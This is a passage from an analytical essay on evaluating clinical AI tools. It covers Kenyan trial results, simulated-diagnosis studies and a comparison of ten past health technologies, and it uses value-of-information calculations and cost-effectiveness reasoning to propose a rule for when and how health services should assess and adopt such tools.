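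For people with no clinician, the alternative to AI is their own judgement. Evidence on chatbots for patients is worrying. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports a study in which ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought needed it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* adds that the chatbot often described the danger correctly but reassured the user anyway. An assessor would still need to know how many of those people would have gone to hospital without the chatbot, and the same question applies to the NHS's triage tool.

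### What a win on simulated cases leaves out

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), both the AI and the physicians could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

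The result is strong evidence about diagnosis. To decide whether to buy the system, a hospital would also need to know how patients fare when their own doctors use it, compared with their current care. In a simulated case every question gets an answer, but a real patient may forget a symptom and a real clinic may be unable to do the test. There may also be little room to improve patients' outcomes. At Penda, 98% of patients had no treatment failure, so better decisions could prevent at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

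The Kenyan trial suggests that much of a model's value can be lost when clinicians don't act on its advice. The panel thought 92% of the red warnings were at least mostly sound, but officers fully followed only 20%. A better model would catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but would not by itself make officers act on the warnings. Clinicians elsewhere may be easier to persuade. Fortune describes a study in which 67% of physicians who first recommended against treatment changed their decision after AI suggested treating. Such influence helps patients only when the AI is right more often than the physician.

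A trial of MAI-DxO could randomise clinicians, as Penda's did, and record the tests they order, the treatments they choose, the cost and what happens to the patients.

### Does waiting for trials cost lives?

OpenAI argues that slow adoption is now the main obstacle to better care, because models have improved faster than clinics have learned to use them. Better care is needed. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A 14-day trial might not have counted sending the child home as a mistake, because the child could have seemed well for months.

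Demanding proof that the tool prevents deaths is also unrealistic. Six of the trial's 9,691 patients died. If AI Consult prevented a tenth of such deaths, it would save about 25 lives a year at Penda, roughly enough to cover every cost in the table if most of those saved were children. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would need nearly five million patients, or twelve years of Penda's visits. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting even modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

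Okumu (2026) argues in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* that the different results of the two Kenyan studies give poorer countries clear reason to be cautious about such tools. A government that had bought AI Consult on the strength of the 2025 study would have expected a visible improvement in patients' health, which the trial did not find. Officers may also lose skills if they come to rely on the model, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise but could not measure in twelve weeks.

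Other uses of the money might save more lives. Kairu and colleagues report that at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic only 16% of Kenyan health facilities could monitor patients' oxygen levels with a pulse oximeter, and only 58% of hospital beds had access to oxygen. A warning to check an infant's oxygen does little good in a clinic without an oximeter. In the paper's model, filling the gaps in basic hospital care for COVID-19 cost less than leaving them and prevented more illness and death.

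Waiting does much harm only if clinics must do without the tool while researchers study it. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the law did not make Penda wait. Penda's roll-out gave half its officers the tool straight away and produced evidence at the same time. Penda also has little sunk cost in the model, because it pays by use and could stop at any time. The objection to rapid adoption is stronger for clinics that would first have to buy computers, connections and electronic records. For them the four cents is a small part of the decision, and the Kenyan trial gives little reason to hurry.

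## What the cases share, where they differ, and a rule for admitting clinical AI

Penda Health can stop paying for its AI adviser at any time. The Department of Health, which had signed ten-year contracts, kept paying for electronic patient records after the National Audit Office had judged them poor value. The table compares ten technologies on the points that most affected the consequences of a wrong decision.

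| Technology | Comparator | Evidence at entry | Who paid | What later evidence showed | Could the buyer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography CAD, US, 1998 | Radiologist alone | Marks on selected images | Medicare and private insurers, per use | No gain in accuracy | Yes, but the separate fee lasted until 2017 |
| NHS electronic records, 2003 | Hospitals' own systems | None | Department of Health, by ten-year contract | Most hospital systems never arrived | Barely |
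| NHS telehealth, 2011 | Usual care | Randomised trial, without its cost results | Local NHS bodies | £92,000 per QALY | Yes, few had bought it |
| Epic sepsis model, US, 2018 | Staff without alerts | Company's accuracy figures | Hospitals, largely in staff time | First version missed two-thirds of cases | Yes, by switching off the alerts |
| Retinal AI, US, 2018 | Specialist examination, or none | Accuracy trial | Medicare, per use | More patients examined | Yes |
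| German health apps, from 2020 | Care without the app | Often no proof at first | Statutory insurers, per use | 34 of 50 provisional apps became permanent | Yes, apart from unpaid refunds |
| AI Consult, Kenya, 2025 | Clinical officer alone | Randomised roll-out | Penda Health | Better decisions, no clear gain in health | Yes |
| AI for colonoscopy, England, 2026 | Colonoscopy without AI | Many randomised trials of polyp detection | Hospitals that choose it | Effect on cancer still unknown | Yes, unless staff lose skills |
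| CaRi-Heart, England, 2026 | Ordinary reading of the scan | Studies predicting deaths | Hospitals that choose it | None yet | Yes |
| AI note-taking, NHS, 2026 | Clinicians' own notes | Two American trials and NHS pilots | NHS technology budget | None yet | Depends on the contracts |

Buyers mostly committed on the basis of evidence about an early step, such as marks on an image, and later studies of treatment or health found less benefit than they had hoped. How much they lost depended on how they paid and whether anyone had set a date for reassessment. Medicare paid for CAD per use but set no deadline, and the NHS was locked into long contracts for its records programme. Germany pays per use and sets a deadline, and it lost comparatively little on apps that failed.

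Some cases don't fit the pattern. Accuracy results alone justified using retinal software in clinics where most patients had no eye examination. The first Epic sepsis model was inaccurate, yet in a small randomised trial patients got antibiotics sooner when a pharmacist also received its warnings. Penda had unusually good evidence from the start, but its patients' health did not clearly improve. The Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, found more cancers with fewer readings.

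We can't estimate the failure rate of clinical AI from these ten technologies, because researchers chose them for close study. Researchers publish fewer papers about unremarkable products that work and about products whose failures go unnoticed.

### Four possible decisions

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, worked out for NICE when to approve a technology, when to reject it, and when to choose something in between. They call the intermediate options "approval with research" and "only in research". NICE's present names are conditional and research-only recommendations. A committee chooses by answering seven questions:

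1. Is the technology expected to be cost-effective?
2. Would adopting it involve large irrecoverable costs?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Can researchers still do that research once the technology is in general use?
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as the price?
6. Is the research worth more than it costs?
7. Is early approval worth more than what it gives up?

Most assessments stop at question 1. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, argue that a technology must pass it to deserve full approval, but that passing is not enough. Once a health service pays for a product everywhere, its maker has little reason to fund another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to randomise patients to go without it. Approval then helps today's patients but deprives later ones of the benefits of the missing evidence.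 A technology that fails question 1 can still deserve a conditional recommendation if only wide use can produce the evidence, for example on rare harms, and if that evidence is worth more than the health lost in the meantime.

Question 4 is easier for software than for drugs, because hospitals can switch a program on in one ward after another in random order. They lose this chance once every ward has the tool and the staff have adapted to it, so a conditional recommendation for AI should require randomisation from the first day.

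Question 2 matters because assessors usually spread the price of equipment over everyone who will ever use it. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) shows why this can mislead, using a machine for treating angina. The treatment cost £19,391 per QALY, just inside a £20,000 limit, and ten years of use would have gained the population a net 1,405 QALYs. The machines themselves cost £170 million, or 19% of the total. If NICE had changed its mind after five years, roughly half of that money would have been wasted. At £20,000 per QALY, that £85 million is worth about 4,300 QALYs, three times the expected gain. The equivalent costs for AI are integration, training, redesigned work and perhaps lost skill.

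*Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* also covers clopidogrel, a heart drug whose price was due to fall when its patent expired. *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions* applies the seven questions to both the drug and the machine. An expected price fall reduces the value of research, because approval may soon be the right decision whatever the study finds.

A research-only recommendation denies some patients a technology that may help them. Claxton and colleagues reply that patients outside the study still get the care they would have had if NICE had said no, so the recommendation doesn't threaten them with worse treatment. They add that NICE already counts the health of patients it cannot identify, and that future patients belong in that group. They accept that access would depend unfairly on factors such as living near a participating hospital. This unfairness is mild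 for AI that reorders a queue, but it would be serious for retinal software in a district with no eye specialist.

### What it is worth to know

Questions 3 and 6 need a number for what a study could achieve. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average health gained by learning the truth before deciding:

EVPI = E[max(NHB, 0)] − max(E[NHB], 0)

NHB is the tool's net health benefit, E is the average over its possible values, and 0 is the value of not adopting the tool. E[max(NHB, 0)] is therefore the average result if the committee knows the true NHB when it decides, and max(E[NHB], 0) is the average result of the best decision it can make today.

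Suppose a tool has a 0.6 chance of gaining 60 QALYs net over its useful life and a 0.4 chance of losing 60.

- Adopting now is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12 QALYs.
- A committee that knew the truth would adopt only a tool that works, which is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 QALYs.
- Information is worth up to 36 − 12 = 24 QALYs, or £312,000 at £13,000 each.

If integration and training also incur an irrecoverable cost of £260,000, equivalent to 20 QALYs, adopting now is worth 12 − 20 = −8 QALYs. Waiting is worth up to 0.6 × (60 − 20) = 24 QALYs, because the health service pays this cost only if the tool works. The health patients lose during the wait must be subtracted from that figure.

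The size of that loss depends on how long the study takes. Suppose the tool is useful for ten years, its effects are spread evenly over that time, and a study settles the question after two years. The table leaves out discounting and the cost of the study.

| Decision | QALYs with no irrecoverable cost | QALYs with an irrecoverable cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for good | 12 | −8 |
| Conditional: use it, study it, drop it if it fails | 31.2 | 11.2 |
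| Research-only for two years, then decide | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

If there are no irrecoverable costs, it is best to use the tool while studying it. Waiting is equally good when the irrecoverable cost reaches 6 QALYs, or £78,000, and better above that. Full approval without a study is worse than either option in both columns, even though the tool passes the usual cost-effectiveness test in the first column.

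Waiting for a study is less worthwhile if the study takes too long. With the irrecoverable cost, a research-only recommendation has no value once the study takes up two-thirds of the tool's useful life. AI products can have short useful lives, and the model in the Kenyan trial was out of date by the time the results appeared. Studies of AI should therefore concentrate on questions whose answers will still apply to later versions, such as whether clinicians act on warnings or whether removing small polyps prevents cancer. Those answers are worth much more than an exact accuracy figure for one release.

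The value of information also grows with the number of patients, while the cost of a study grows much more slowly. If ten health services of the same size faced this decision, the answer would be worth up to 240 QALYs to them together, but each might think the study too expensive to run alone.

A lower price can make up for some of the missing evidence. If we leave out the irrecoverable cost and assume nobody could study the tool once it was in general use, approval is worth 12 QALYs and a research-only recommendation 28.8. The maker would have to cut its charges over the ten years by about £420,000 before immediate approval became the better choice. On the average result alone, the tool would still have looked cost-effective if the maker had raised those charges by £156,000. Claxton and colleagues argue more generally that uncertainty and irrecoverable costs lower the price at which a committee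 should approve. A tool that might do harm may not merit approval even if it is free.

### Who should do the assessment

Makers and hospitals could do these calculations themselves, but published evaluations suggest that they would nearly always find the AI good value. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 economic evaluations, published between 2013 and 2023, of AI tools that tailor care to the patient. Of 46 main results that used QALYs or a similar measure, 41 (89%) were favourable. In 26 of these the AI saved money, and in 15 it cost more but met the study's own cost-effectiveness threshold. Four results were unfavourable and one was undecided.

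The gains were mostly tiny, with a median of 0.006 QALYs per person (about two days of full health) and a median saving of $26. When the gain is that small, an analyst's assumptions can reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues found that a tool's net value was $665 lower (plausible range $174 to $1,157) when analysts compared it with the best alternative instead of usual care. The median net value in the main results was $212. In 35% of the modelled studies, the analysts had not used the best alternative as the comparator.

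Other omissions favoured the AI. Only 6 of 50 analyses allowed for clinicians who don't follow the tool's advice, although the Kenyan officers often ignored it. Only 16 gave a detailed breakdown of the AI's cost.

The evidence on funding is weaker than the review suggests. Company-funded studies reported a net value $248 higher than publicly funded ones, which Zhang and colleagues call concerning, but the plausible range for the difference ran from $972 lower to $1,469 higher. The case for independent assessment depends on the choice of comparator and on what analysts left out.

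Two analyses of colonoscopy software reached very different conclusions. In the review, software that finds polyps was the most valuable tool, at $10,669 per person, but NICE's analysts gave each product only about an even chance of being cost-effective. The analyses covered different patients and health systems, so both could be right, but a hospital that read only one would be badly informed.

Independent assessors don't necessarily refuse more often, and NICE has allowed at least one product in most of its digital evaluations. But when NICE approves a product, it states the comparator and usually lists the evidence still missing, and others can check its reasoning.

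### An entry rule

No agency has adopted the rule below. It is an inference from the cases and from the framework of Claxton and colleagues, and its details are open to argument.

Assessment should start when the information is likely to be worth more than it costs to get. Projects in the research programme that published Claxton and colleagues' 2012 report cost between £40,000 and more than £1 million at the time, or about 3 to 77 QALYs at £13,000 per QALY. A clinic trying a note-taking tool on a monthly licence has too little at stake to justify that expense. Any of three things should trigger an assessment: a national budget or insurer will pay for the tool, the tool will act without a clinician checking each result, or installing it will commit large costs that can't be recovered. A feature added free to software a hospital already owns should count too, since Epic's alerts used staff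 time regardless of the licence fee.

The assessor names the comparator before seeing the results. It should be the best care that patients could realistically get where the tool will be used. For retinal software, that may be a trained grader in one region and no examination in another. If a cheap alternative without AI exists, such as shorter notes or offering statins to everyone whose heart scan shows plaque, the assessor should also compare the tool with that.

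The evidence required then depends on what could go wrong and how much it would cost to undo.

| Kind of tool | Example | Evidence needed before wide use | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to remove, with a clinician checking each output | AI note-taking | Small test of errors and time saved | Conditional, with a roll-out in random order |
| Replaces a person's reading | First grader of eye photographs | Missed cases and false alarms against those readers, on local images | Research-only until that comparison, then conditional |
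| Finds more disease or predicts risk | Colonoscopy and heart-scan software | Effect on treatment and health, or on a surrogate that trials support | Conditional if a trial can run during use, otherwise research-only |
| Costly to install or hard to remove | AI built into a national record system | Finished product working at several sites, with independent costs | Research-only at a few sites |

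Where patients get nothing now, good accuracy should be enough to start using an AI tool, if effective treatment exists and patients can get it. Under this table, CaRi-Heart would have received a conditional recommendation instead of NICE's routine one, because a randomised trial could run while hospitals used it.

The entry price should reflect the chance that the tool fails, and the buyer should pay per use or on a short licence. Claxton and colleagues point out that under a predictable policy, makers can accept a research-only recommendation at a high price, cut the price to win approval, or do the study before launch. If public money pays for the study and the result is good, the maker can raise its price, so the health service benefits mainly when the result is bad. Makers should therefore help pay for the study, and an independent body should run it.

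Before relying on the tool, each site runs it silently, counts the false alarms and sets its own threshold. A silent run could have shown, before any woman got a letter, that Google's mammography software flagged more women on live scans than on stored ones.

Every permission has an end date. NICE can already set one, but Claxton and colleagues argue that threatening to remove a technology because its maker skipped the research isn't credible. The committee would have the same evidence on the end date as on the first day, and patients could fairly ask why they were losing something it had thought worth having. The maker should lose income instead. From the end date, the price drops to the bare cost of running the software until the study's results are in, and patients keep access. Germany already does something similar with apps that fail. Some makers would withdraw their products, so the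 buyer needs a plan for working without them.

Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues argue that a single assessment no longer suits software that changes after launch. They propose matching the evidence to five stages, from preclinical work through silent running, early clinical use and comparative trials to long-term surveillance, and are still piloting the scheme. Under the entry rule, a major update would reopen the assessment. An update would count as major if it brought a new underlying model, a new use, or a change in performance large enough to reverse the original verdict. For smaller updates, the maker would retest the software on a fixed set of cases never used for training. If a smaller update changed what clinicians see, the maker would need to run a live comparison instead.

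The contract should set the terms for withdrawing the tool before it is installed, including who pays to remove it and how the hospital gets its data back. Staff also have to be able to work without it. An endoscopy unit could run some sessions each month with the software off, which would protect skills and, if the unit chose the sessions at random, provide a comparison group.

### Objections to the rule

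Goldsack (2026), writing for the Digital Medicine Society in *What we choose to value in the artificial intelligence era of healthcare*, says that a model updated every few months fits badly with assessments that may take years. She adds that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but relatively few are in wide routine use.

NICE's early assessments take about six months, whereas a delay of years would be hard to defend. In the example above, a six-month delay loses an average of 0.6 QALYs, and the information is worth up to 24. Even for a tool certain to gain 60 QALYs, the delay would lose only 3. The shortage of assessors is a more serious problem. Goldsack reports that many agencies lack people who understand AI and data science, which is a reason to trigger few assessments and to assess similar products together. It also helps if regulators and payers agree early on the evidence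 they want. In April 2026 the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare announced a scheme called RAPID to do this for breakthrough devices, so that one set of studies can serve both.

Another complaint is that QALYs miss much of what AI offers. Zhang and colleagues mention patients' sense of control and smoother work for staff, and only 3 of the 48 evaluations they reviewed discussed how the tool engaged patients. An ordinary assessment can count some of these benefits as avoided costs. For the rest, a committee can use its judgement, as long as it states how much health would be lost. In the invented example of the AI reader that lost 32 QALYs per 100,000 scans, a committee could still recommend the software because patients liked faster results, but it would have to say that the faster results were worth losing those 32 QALYs.

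Some doctors would replace the calculation with a scorecard. Medical Economics' *Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue* (2026) describes Total Mission Value, a framework by emergency physicians Andrew Taylor and Arwen Declan that rates a tool on patient care, staff experience, operations, economic impact, and education and research. They suggest that a hospital unable to define a scorecard for its AI may need to postpone buying it. That is good advice, and it would have stopped several purchases in the table of cases. But Taylor and Declan acknowledge that the scorecard has no validated measures and no method for weighing the domains against each other. Two hospitals could give a tool the same scores and reach opposite decisions, and neither would have considered what else it could do with the money.

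The scorecard is more useful as a list of outcomes for a study to measure. For AI note-taking, these include after-hours work, burnout and the cost of replacing doctors who leave. Robert Wachter, who chaired the review of NHS computing, told Medical Economics that replacing a primary care doctor is often estimated to cost around $1 million. At an assumed $1,500 per licence, preventing one resignation would pay for more than 600 licences. An ordinary assessment can include that saving once a study has measured it.

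Hospital managers may prefer return on investment, which is benefits minus costs, divided by costs. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, calculate it for software that checks stroke patients' brain scans for blocked arteries. They add up the staff time, equipment and software needed at each step, allowing for uncertainty in how long each takes. The software breaks even at about 3,992 patients a year. If savings rise in proportion to patients and costs stay fixed, a hospital with 5,000 patients a year would earn a return of about 25%.

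That is useful for planning a budget. But a hospital with 2,000 stroke patients would reject the software even if each of them would gain as much health as a patient in the larger hospital. Software that freed staff time but delayed treatment could also have a high return. Idoko and colleagues present the method as a first step when data on patients' health are missing, and say that a full economic evaluation is still important.

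The hardest objection is that useful AI may stay out of medicine, regardless of the evidence, because of how doctors are paid. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models doctors who earn a fee for each report and have some influence over what insurers cover. In the model, doctors save time and keep the full fee when AI helps with a report, but lose the fee when AI writes the report alone.

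In an invented example, a radiologist makes $20 on each X-ray report, and AI saves her practice $10 of work per X-ray, so she supports it. If the software improves until it can report 60% of X-rays alone, her practice loses an average of $12 in fees per X-ray and still saves only $10, so she opposes it. At 90%, it loses $18 in fees, for a net loss of $8. If the insurer gives a dollar of benefit to patients twice the weight of a dollar to radiologists, then in the model it stops extending coverage when the next use is worth less to patients than half the radiologist's net loss. That threshold rises from $1 at 60% to $4 at 90%, so patients miss more valuable uses as the software improves.

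If the same insurer also decides how often a radiologist must check the AI's work, it covers more AI but requires checks that patients would not choose to pay for. In Fooken and colleagues' numerical example, patients lose less when a body that doctors can't influence sets the number of checks.

The paper has no data on coverage decisions, and Fooken and colleagues do not attribute motives to anyone. They report that American radiology bodies supported assistive AI in 2020 and opposed software that reads scans without a doctor's confirmation. Those bodies said performance could vary between sites, and the sepsis and mammography results support this. Paying doctors a salary, as Danish public hospitals do, removes the conflict, while a fixed payment per case reverses it, so doctors would gain from too few checks. The model does fit the history of CAD, which earned American clinics a fee and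 displaced no radiologist.

An entry rule could make this problem worse if the professions that stand to lose income decide how much evidence a replacement needs. The assessor should therefore apply the same test of net health benefit to AI that replaces a doctor's reading, AI that adds to it, and any human check of the AI's results. Singapore's human check of positive eye scans paid for itself. At £13,000 per QALY, a check that adds £5 to the cost of every X-ray would have to gain about 0.0004 QALYs per patient to be worth its cost, or one extra year of full health for every 2,600 patients.
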